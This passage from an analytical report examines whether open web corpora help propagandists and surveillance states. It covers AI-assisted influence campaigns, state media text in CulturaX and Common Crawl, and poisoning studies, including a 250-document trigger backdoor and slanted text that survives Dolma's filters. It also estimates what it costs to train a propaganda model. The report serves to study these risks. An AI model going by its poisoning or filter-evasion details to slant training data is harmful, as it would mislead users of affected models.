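- A measure of how many topics each article mixed rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Wack and colleagues call this almost double, though it is an increase of about 55%. Guns and crime came up more often, even after allowing for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.
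- In a survey of 880 Americans, articles about Ukraine from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The earlier ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible.

The design can't rule out that something else, such as the budget or the staff, changed at the same time, and the survey used only ten articles from each period. Still, the operators used a commercial model and the day's news to produce more material, and more varied material, without losing readers' trust. The instructions in each request supplied the slant, and there is no sign in the leaked notes that the operators used a corpus or tuned the model.

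### GoLaxy

A Chinese company seems to have gone further. According to *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson, 2026), a Vanderbilt University team uncovered internal documents in August 2025 from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that says it has worked for Chinese intelligence and the military. A research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the firm in 2010, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) places it among the for-profit firms that help the Chinese Communist Party sway opinion abroad.

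GoLaxy, which publicly sells analysis of public sentiment, privately claimed that its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, could aim content at individual social media users, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. DiMolfetta's *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* reports that the company had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. Vanderbilt researchers told Defense One (2025) that the firm had already run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. Its claims about precision deserve some doubt, because companies tend to overstate what their products can do in internal documents.

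According to the researchers' essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy's public platform works with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, and with a Chinese company's supercomputers. The personal profiles come from data the firm harvests, much of it from social media. A web corpus could not replace that data because it seldom keeps one person's posts together.

### What OpenAI caught in 2026

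OpenAI's February 2026 threat report describes several influence campaigns whose operators used ChatGPT, and the company's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes another. The table shows what the operators got from language models and what they had to get elsewhere.

| Campaign | What language models did | What came from elsewhere | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
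| Rybar, a Russian network | wrote posts and batches of comments in several languages | channels with large existing audiences | over 150,000 views for one post |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin", an invented expert on Africa, probably Russian | wrote long articles and social media posts | a fake biography with a law student's photo, and Facebook pages posing as news outlets | articles on African news sites; about 3,000 followers on the largest known page |
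| Support for Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | wrote short news items and comments, translated articles | fake news pages and a hired operator in Pakistan | a few hundred followers per page; some articles on regional news sites |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians | edited status reports; locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen helped with the operations | hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts | mostly negligible where OpenAI could trace the posts |
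| International Burke Institute, a fake think tank run from Russia | wrote promotional posts and replies | a website on which 34 of 36 sampled articles were copies | few views for most posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers on related Telegram channels |

A Rybar operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 from an account with 827. Because all six came from the same model and the same request, the difference in views was probably due to the audience.

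The Chinese case shows how easily operators can switch models. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without it. The campaign's videos had single-digit views. In June, OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two more groups of probably Chinese accounts. Some of them asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms (OpenAI, *June 2026 Threat Report*, 2026), which is help with distribution that a text corpus does not provide.

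### Why campaigns skip the corpus

In every one of these campaigns, the operators used a model that somebody else had already trained. GPT-3, DeepSeek and Qwen were trained on web text, and an open corpus may have helped some of their developers, but the propagandists didn't need to handle one themselves. When they supplied their own text, it was specific, such as that morning's Fox News story, a migration institute's article to plagiarise, or a congressman's profile. A corpus can't supply that morning's news, and although it contains many old articles to copy, a search engine finds those just as well.

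Disinformation operators have rarely lacked text. Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its height around the 2016 US election with a team of 400, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week in 2023, and for most of that time it copied them. A language model makes the copying harder to recognise and the slant easier to control, but the operators still have to find readers.

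This evidence overrepresents campaigns that someone detected. OpenAI wouldn't notice a group that ran its own model privately unless a member also used ChatGPT for paperwork, as the Chinese user did. Not all political use of AI is covert. In interviews for a separate study, also called *Generative Propaganda*, Indian creators said they often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

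A propagandist might still choose the corpus in some cases. One, as with surveillance, is when existing models handle the target language badly. Another is when a government wants a model to reflect its worldview from the start, and so selects the training data instead of correcting the model afterwards. Grover is a small precedent for selecting the data, since it wrote news better than GPT-2 because its builders had chosen what to train it on. A state could do the same today with the political folders of Dolma 3, though its aim would be to control the output of its own citizens' chatbots at least as much as to run fake accounts abroad.

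## Can propaganda reach AI models through open corpora?

The propagandists described so far wrote for human readers, but a state could also write for the software that collects training data. It could do this without downloading a corpus, by publishing many web pages that give its own account of events. Common Crawl would archive some of those pages, and some of the archived pages would end up in corpora such as FineWeb and Dolma, which developers use to train models. People who later asked such a model about the war in Ukraine or China's leaders might get the state's account without knowing where it came from.

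Researchers have counted state propaganda in open corpora and trained small models on slanted text to see whether the models' answers change. But nobody outside the companies can retrain ChatGPT or Claude without the propaganda and compare the answers, so any conclusion about what shaped commercial models is an inference.

### Chinese state text in CulturaX

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six linked studies, five of them about China. The researchers began with two collections of what they call "state-coordinated media": 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the Chinese central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

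They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens built from Common Crawl. They compared five-word sequences and counted two documents as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check that cut-off, two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that in 85.6% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a shared source. The other assistant's figure was 94.8%.

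About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents it contains from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, while the rate for pages about football or the weather was near the average.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking official addresses would miss most of them. Most matching pages shared only a section with the state text, often because the crawler had captured several items on one page. The 1.64% figure therefore overstates the share of words that match, but it probably understates the state's reach, since the two collections cover only part of what the government scripts or approves.

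Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state text, gave each model the first ten words and checked how closely it reproduced the rest. In January 2025, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The state phrases were also harder to predict than the ordinary ones, so lucky guesses are a poor explanation, and the models had very probably seen this wording in training. The test can't show whether it came through Common Crawl or a company's own crawler. It also can't show how much of it there was, because the researchers chose the phrases a model was most likely to have memorised.

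### What happened when a model read more of it

In only one of the six studies, the researchers changed a model's training data. They continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on state-controlled but unscripted news on similar topics and from similar dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese pages from CulturaX. The researchers then gave each version the same tuning in English so that it could answer questions. They asked 144 questions about Chinese politics and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from the model without the extra text.

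After the model had read 6,400 scripted articles, its new answer was the more favourable one almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text pushed the model the same way, but less. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one that had read ordinary pages both said yes, while the version that had read 64,000 scripted articles said China was a democratic country. The effect carried over to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less strongly to Korean, because these languages share some written characters with simplified Chinese.

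This is good evidence that such text can change a model's answers, but much weaker evidence of how far it changes them in practice. The model was trained on the state text last and in one block, and models tend to be influenced most by their most recent training data. A developer would scatter the same articles among trillions of other words. Waight and colleagues say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training, and present the result as a plausible mechanism.

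### Audits of commercial models

If state text has shaped commercial models, the models should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. In November 2023, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers to hide the original language, and nine research assistants picked the more favourable answer in each pair. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would give.

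When a language model was the judge, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in between. The pattern was the same for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

By varying the language of the question, these audits show that language changes the answer, but they can't show why. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China than English speakers do, even without any instruction from the state. Censors also delete critical pages, so the pages that remain are more favourable even if nobody scripted them. In the Llama experiment, ordinary Chinese pages also made the model more favourable to the government, which fits either explanation.

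The last study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The researchers asked four models, in that language and in English, about each country's leaders and institutions. Where Reporters Without Borders rated the press less free, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little, or the English ones were slightly more favourable.

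This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways, including how much people write online. Waight and colleagues ruled out one alternative, that models are more flattering in some languages, by asking about the United States and China in the same languages and finding the pattern only for the speakers' own country. They argue that state control of the media is the best single explanation for all six results, although each could have another cause.

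Most of the models in these audits date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the China audit and the 37-country audit with the newest models available at publication, and report on their companion website that the results held.

A separate comparison shows that a government can achieve much more by regulating the developer. For 99% of the questions about China, the judge rated the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1's answer as more favourable to China than GPT-4o's, whether the researchers asked in Chinese or English.

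### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been unintentional. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of items, is probably trying to influence models. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of language models. *Pravda in the pipeline* (DFRLab, April 2026) found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

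That is a thousandfold rise, but the archive is very large. The November 2025 crawl alone contains 2.29 billion pages, according to *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025), and *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) gives 2.14 billion for a more recent one. Even if all 40,000 Pravda pages had been in the November crawl, they would have made up one page in 57,000. Corpus builders then discard most pages, and DFRLab did not measure how many Pravda pages remain.

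DFRLab predicts that this material will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It could not test this because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, was trained on text up to December 2023, before the network had published most of its pages. The prediction may still be right for narrow subjects that few others write about, where a small number of pages could make up most of the training text.

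DFRLab could test for older propaganda by giving the model the opening of a known article and seeing whether it continued with the original text. When it tried this with a January 2023 RT article that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.

The result shows that Llama had learned the article. It doesn't show that a chatbot built on Llama would repeat the story as fact, because a model can memorise a claim along with many rebuttals of it. DFRLab did not ask the model for a conclusion about the laboratories.

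Two other campaigns left much less trace:

- Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, had nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites in the 2023 archive. The model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tried.
- Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, built websites that load their text with a script after the page opens. Common Crawl's software doesn't run such scripts, so it saved empty pages.

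Press releases on the Glassbridge sites did load normally, and the model reproduced one from China's state broadcaster almost verbatim. That release also went out through PR Newswire, a commercial service, so the model may have learned it elsewhere.

DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as a sign that propaganda in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily reach a model, since Meta filters the data first. That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly text that appears repeatedly, so Llama could have trained on thousands of Doppelgänger pages and still be unable to reproduce one.

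### Are 250 documents enough?

To support its warning, DFRLab says that as few as 250 malicious documents can compromise the answers of even very large models, and that only a full retrain can repair the damage. The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

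The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each poisoned document contained a short passage of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. In a further experiment, a trigger made an existing model switch from English to German.

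These results don't support DFRLab's use of them. A trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, so nothing there counteracts what the model learns about it. But a model's view of the war in Ukraine comes from a vast number of pages with conflicting accounts, and 250 more pages would have to outweigh them. Souly and colleagues describe what they tested as a "narrow subset" of such attacks, and they did not test whether the behaviour survives the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, so a full retrain may not be the only remedy.

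Two other studies come closer to propaganda because they tried to change a model's preferences for every user, with no trigger. The earlier one, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), found that slanted pretraining text left models favouring the planted side of a comparison even after alignment training. Souly and colleagues point out that the study's larger models were trained on less text than developers would normally use, which may have helped the slant persist.

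Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained five small models on web text from Dolma 3. They mixed in statements that favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. Then they measured how often each model found a statement for the favoured company more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. Without bias, the score would be about 50%. These are the results for the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters:

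| Slanted share of training text | Score after pretraining | Score after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

A tiny share of slanted text moved the model by 11 points. Ordinary tuning then removed most of the effect, and removed more of it in larger models than in smaller ones. If that trend continues, models of commercial size would keep little of it. However, the largest model tested was very small by current standards, and a preference for a company is simpler than a political opinion.

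These small shares also amount to a lot of text. In Olmo 3's training mix, 0.001% would be 59 million tokens about a single comparison. All the English Pravda pages together may make up a similar share of one crawl, but they cover hundreds of subjects. The share may also be the wrong measure. With 0.001% slanted text, the shift after pretraining grew from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest, which was trained on 20 times as much text and so 20 times as many slanted statements. The amount of slanted text may matter for opinions, as it did for the trigger phrases, or larger models may learn a slant more easily. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

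Graf and colleagues also tested whether filtering would catch text planted on other people's web pages. They simulated this on archived copies and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. Of the altered pages that reached the filters, 5.5% survived, compared with 7.2% of the same pages with their original text. The filters therefore discard most such pages, but they do so for general quality, and the planted text makes little difference. Because Ai2 publishes its filters, a propagandist could also check pages against them before posting, though Graf and colleagues leave open how much that would help.

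### What happens when publishers block the crawler

The balance of a corpus also depends on who withdraws from it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) introduced WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million state media articles extracted from FineWeb and FineWeb-2. Their definition of state media includes both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose editorial line a government controls, such as RT. They separate the two groups using ratings from State Media Monitor, a database of state media outlets.

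In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. The last two columns below multiply these figures to give each group's share of the whole corpus:

| Crawls | State media, share of all English pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all pages | Independent outlets, share of all pages |
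|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.36% | 39% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| early 2017 | 0.6% | about 60% | 0.36% | 0.24% |
| 2025 | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets have about half the share of English pages that they had in early 2017. They dominate state media pages mainly because independent broadcasters have nearly disappeared from the data. Li and colleagues found that the controlled share of state media pages jumped twice. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. From late 2024, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less, which they attribute to publishers opting out of web crawling.

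A site can opt out of crawling by listing the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, which Common Crawl's software obeys. Reputable publishers do this far more than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets. Of those rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 60.0% of reputable news sites block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

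Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that outlets with a high factual rating supplied 0.46% of FineWeb's tokens in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025. They draw no causal conclusion, and neither their figures nor those of Li and colleagues can prove that blocking caused the decline. But the timing fits, and blocking is the easiest explanation for why independent pages collapsed while controlled ones stayed. Publishers block crawlers to stop AI companies from using their work without payment, but an unintended result is that the corpora contain less independent reporting alongside the propaganda.

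The "controlled" rating describes a government's power over an outlet, not whether a given article is true. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%. Part of the difference arises because the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled in 2025. Al Jazeera also counts as controlled.

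Averages across the whole corpus also hide subjects with very lopsided coverage. Li and colleagues counted English-language articles from controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine and found 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. Of the 1,476 topics in these articles, more than 1,100 appeared only on the Russian side. The count excludes private Ukrainian news sites, so it understates how much of Ukraine's side a model would be trained on.

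Such articles can also influence a chatbot that wasn't trained on them, if it looks them up while answering. Li and colleagues gave four models state-media articles to consult on territorial disputes. In 8 of 16 comparisons, the answers agreed with Wikipedia less often than when the models had nothing to consult, and they agreed more often in only 2. A developer can fix this by blocking a site from the search results, but that doesn't undo the effect of training on the site's text.

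### Languages with little text

In small languages, a few outlets can supply much of everything a model reads. The table shows the shares that Li and colleagues found in FineWeb-2, with the last column again multiplied from the other two:

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
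| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |

For comparison, state media supply 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese ones. The Chinese figure counts only pages on the outlets' own sites, so it misses the copied wording that Waight and colleagues found elsewhere. Ordinary Russian pages also lean towards the state's views, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), because Russian law suppresses competing ones. The paper gives this as one reason for filtering Russian-language text with special care when building a multilingual model.

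Roughly one Uyghur page in ten therefore comes from a controlled outlet. Some of these outlets may not be Chinese, because the controlled category includes Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster with a Uyghur service. Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in languages like Uyghur, where there is little other text and most speakers live in one country. Neither team tested this by training a model on the Uyghur pages.

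## How much does a release add to what a misuser already has?

A laboratory that wants Uyghur text can download FineWeb-2, but the same pages are in Common Crawl, and many are still on the web. Judging the release requires estimating its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models:

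1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the harm that already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to that harm or get past those defences.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

How much a release adds depends heavily on the misuse. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and many such models run on a phone. They judged it low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. Models have since become much better at finding flaws, so the estimate for that misuse would need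 redoing.

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The study of disinformation, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. It left out the cost of distribution, such as keeping up fake accounts and evading moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably larger. Even a complete analysis doesn't settle whether to publish, because the framework has no way of weighing harm against benefits and can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

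For data, the comparison has to be wider. A model is useful as soon as someone runs it, but a corpus is useful only after someone has searched it, sorted it or trained a model on it. A misuser who wants a model can skip all that by downloading one, so the existing means include trained models as well as other sources of text. Applied to the four kinds of misuse described so far, the framework gives roughly this:

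| Threat | Existing means | Existing defences | What a released corpus adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investigator looks up thousands of named people | search engines, Common Crawl, paid researchers | search engines log and block heavy users; people delete pages | private searches, without the work of cleaning the raw archive |
| A state monitors what people post | open-weight models, live collection of posts | platforms can block collection; few defences inside the state's own borders | hardly anything in English or Mandarin; training text in languages that models handle badly |
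| Someone links a pseudonymous account to a real person | the live web and a capable language model | model providers can ban users; people can reveal less | little, unless the corpus keeps each person's text together |
| A propagandist writes false stories in bulk | open-weight and hosted models | platforms remove fake accounts; hosted models may refuse | almost nothing |

In the first row, a corpus adds harm mainly by weakening the two defences listed. Common Crawl weakens both in the same way and did so for years before Dolma existed.

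### What a misuser could use instead

Common Crawl is the closest substitute for a web corpus. It offers its archive free for any purpose, including commercial use (*CORTEX*, 2026), but working with the raw archive takes some skill. *Chitrakshara* (2026) describes a team that repeatedly hit download limits while collecting pages in Indian languages from 95 crawls. The team had to build its own system to move 24 terabytes of filtered metadata, and then processed the records of 230 million web addresses in under a day.

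Ready-made software makes it easier to turn a web crawl into a pretraining corpus. Hugging Face built FineWeb with a public tool called datatrove, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* used the same tool to process its own crawl, following many of FineWeb's steps. Anyone who couldn't get FineWeb could do the same or use another corpus.

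The live web is usually better than any archive for finding out about particular people. *DataParasite Enables Scalable and Repurposable Online Data Curation* (2026) presents public software that uses a hosted model (one run on its company's servers) to search the web and compile records. For comparison, it estimates that a research assistant paid $20 an hour could look up about 30 simple records an hour, or $0.66 each. Checking 10,000 names by hand would cost about $6,600, which a police department or a large law firm could afford. A corpus would make the same search cheaper and keep it private.

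Anyone who needs a model rather than text can download an open-weight one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best of them less than a year behind the best closed models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the gap at 6 to 12 months. Hosted models are more capable, but their providers can watch for abuse and close accounts. These measures do not stop a determined operator for long, as shown by the Chinese user whom ChatGPT refused to help with a campaign against a Japanese politician.

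### A cost example

A propaganda office that wants its own language model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics processor (GPU), could pretrain one on an open corpus or tune a model that somebody else has published.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to correct the model. Two trillion tokens is a realistic amount of text, since Kandpal and colleagues used that much for one of their 7-billion-parameter Common Pile models. Pretraining then takes:

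6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations

An Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU, can do at most 989.4 trillion operations a second, according to *It's All Training* (2026). Renting one cost about $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). This estimate assumes that the GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, and that the office uses 100 million tokens of its own material for tuning, which is already a lot of propaganda.

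| Job | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 | $9 |
| Pretrain it on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 58,000 | $172,000 |
| Pretrain a model with the computing Meta used for Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | $1.5 million |

These figures cover GPU time for one successful run and leave out staff, storage and failed attempts. They also depend on rental prices. In mid-October, transactions averaged $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the pretraining run would have cost between $160,000 and $206,000. If the chips ran at only 20% of their peak speed, the rate *It's All Training* assumes for its own work, every cost in the table would double.

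Pretraining costs 20,000 times as much as tuning because it uses 20,000 times as much text. The gap was similar in 2023, when *FinGPT* put the cost of its own tuning run at $262 and the cost of pretraining other models at up to $4.23 million.

The $172,000 would also buy a much worse model than the office could download for free. The Common Pile model of this size was only about as good as Llama 2, from 2023. A state that wanted full control over its model's training data could easily afford the run, but the cost helps explain why ordinary propagandists have had no use for a corpus.

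### Where a corpus could be the scarce input

There are four cases where the alternatives are weaker and a release could give a misuser something hard to find elsewhere.

Text in minority languages is rare even in a huge web archive. *Chitrakshara* puts all Indian languages together at about 1% of Common Crawl's data. FineWeb-2 saves a misuser the search for such pages, but the search takes fairly little computing. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) describes a search for French-based creole languages, such as Haitian and Mauritian, through 21 terabytes of Common Crawl text. A first pass over about 2.6 billion pages took 288 processors between 2 and 4.5 hours. A state laboratory could do the same for Uyghur, although it would still have to clean the text it found.

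A release adds more when it contains text that no crawler could have collected, such as scanned books or transcribed broadcasts. Kandpal and colleagues transcribed more than 470,000 hours of YouTube video for the Common Pile. A similar collection of Tibetan speech would help people who build Tibetan spelling checkers and school software, but also the laboratory in Beijing that wants to monitor Tibetans.

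An attacker needs plenty of one person's writing in one place, and web corpora mostly scatter it. *CORTEX* compares five ways of building a web corpus, including those behind FineWeb and C4, and only its own extracts page metadata, which can include the author's name. Forum and chat archives do keep people's messages together, but the Common Pile's forum posts, GitHub discussions and Ubuntu chat logs came from bulk archives that were already public, so an attacker could have used those instead. The added risk would be much larger if a releaser were the first to publish such records in bulk, or matched one person's accounts across several sites.

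**Labelled examples.** A releaser who published posts already sorted by political sensitivity would save a security service some work, and how much depends on the language. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that it cost $66,428 to have hosted models process about a million documents for a training set, or about $0.07 each. At that price, 10,000 labelled posts would cost about $700, and probably less, since posts are shorter than those documents, which averaged over 1,000 words. A provider might refuse the job, but a locally run open-weight model could do it. In a language that models handle poorly, people have to do the labelling, so a published set of Tibetan posts sorted by political topic would add far more than an English one.

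**Pages that have since disappeared.** FineWeb-2 draws on Common Crawl captures from 2013 to April 2024. Hugging Face masked email and IP addresses, but names and phone numbers may remain, as *EngGPT2* (2026) points out. Common Crawl still has the same captures of most vanished pages. If it deletes one, for instance because the site's owner asks, the corpus becomes a scarce copy. Old captures may also become more valuable with time, since many sites began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023 and newer crawls can't replace what the older ones collected.

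### Do small additions add up?

Each of these estimates compares one corpus with everything already available, and critics of marginal-risk reasoning object to that baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline, since a new model may add a lot of risk compared with a world without modern AI but hardly any compared with the most dangerous models already released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the result a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing.

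The sharpest criticism of the marginal-risk argument is *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares AI developers to a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. One commenter imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. Any two of them bring the chance of catastrophe to 96%, and the third raises it to 99.2%. Each developer could therefore claim a marginal risk of only 3.2 percentage points.

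Open corpora have accumulated as the critics describe. In 2019, Gokaslan and Cohen had to rebuild OpenAI's WebText. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compared FineWeb with nine other open web collections, the largest of which had 20 trillion tokens. No single corpus changed much, but because of them all, anyone who wants to pretrain a model no longer has to assemble a corpus first.

Preparing training text from a raw crawl takes considerable work. The German project in *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) needed two large computing clusters to filter and deduplicate Common Crawl text. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) puts data curation at about 15% of the total computing for its models, which includes only sampling and testing datasets, not extracting text from a raw crawl. For Grover, the 2019 fake-news generator, extraction cost $10,000 of the $35,000 total. If the same shares held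 for the $172,000 run, an open corpus would save between $30,000 and $70,000 in computing, plus months of skilled labour. The text would also be better, since every cleaning step in FineWeb's pipeline improved the models that Hugging Face trained to test it.

It is also uncomfortable to rely on an estimate that is low only because other people have already published. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes AI companies' safety policies that allow weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds such a provision in Google DeepMind's policy. Ai2 and Hugging Face could likewise each justify releasing a corpus by pointing to the other's.

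The reply is strongest where corpora are substitutes for one another. Two careless laboratories are nearly twice as likely to start a pandemic as one, because each could start its own. But a misuser who has one English corpus gains little from a second filtered from the same Common Crawl pages, since the two contain much of the same text. Small additions also accumulate only if they are larger than zero. A propagandist who tunes a downloaded model for $9 never pretrains, and so gets no direct benefit from ten open corpora or the work of curating them. Someone who does pretrain can also avoid that work by having language models write the corpus. *It's All Training* describes one that took about 6,100 GPU-hours, or $18,000 at November's price, not counting development work and the use of a commercial model to set it up.

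If Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped publishing models tomorrow, the ones already downloaded would stay in circulation. But those models would slowly go out of date, and after some years a fresh corpus might matter more to a misuser than it does now.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that marginal risk is usually the right measure for harms that exist without AI, as surveillance and propaganda do. But it recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the Uyghur case, a corpus might improve a monitoring system only slightly, but slightly better monitoring of millions of people who already face severe repression is still a serious harm.

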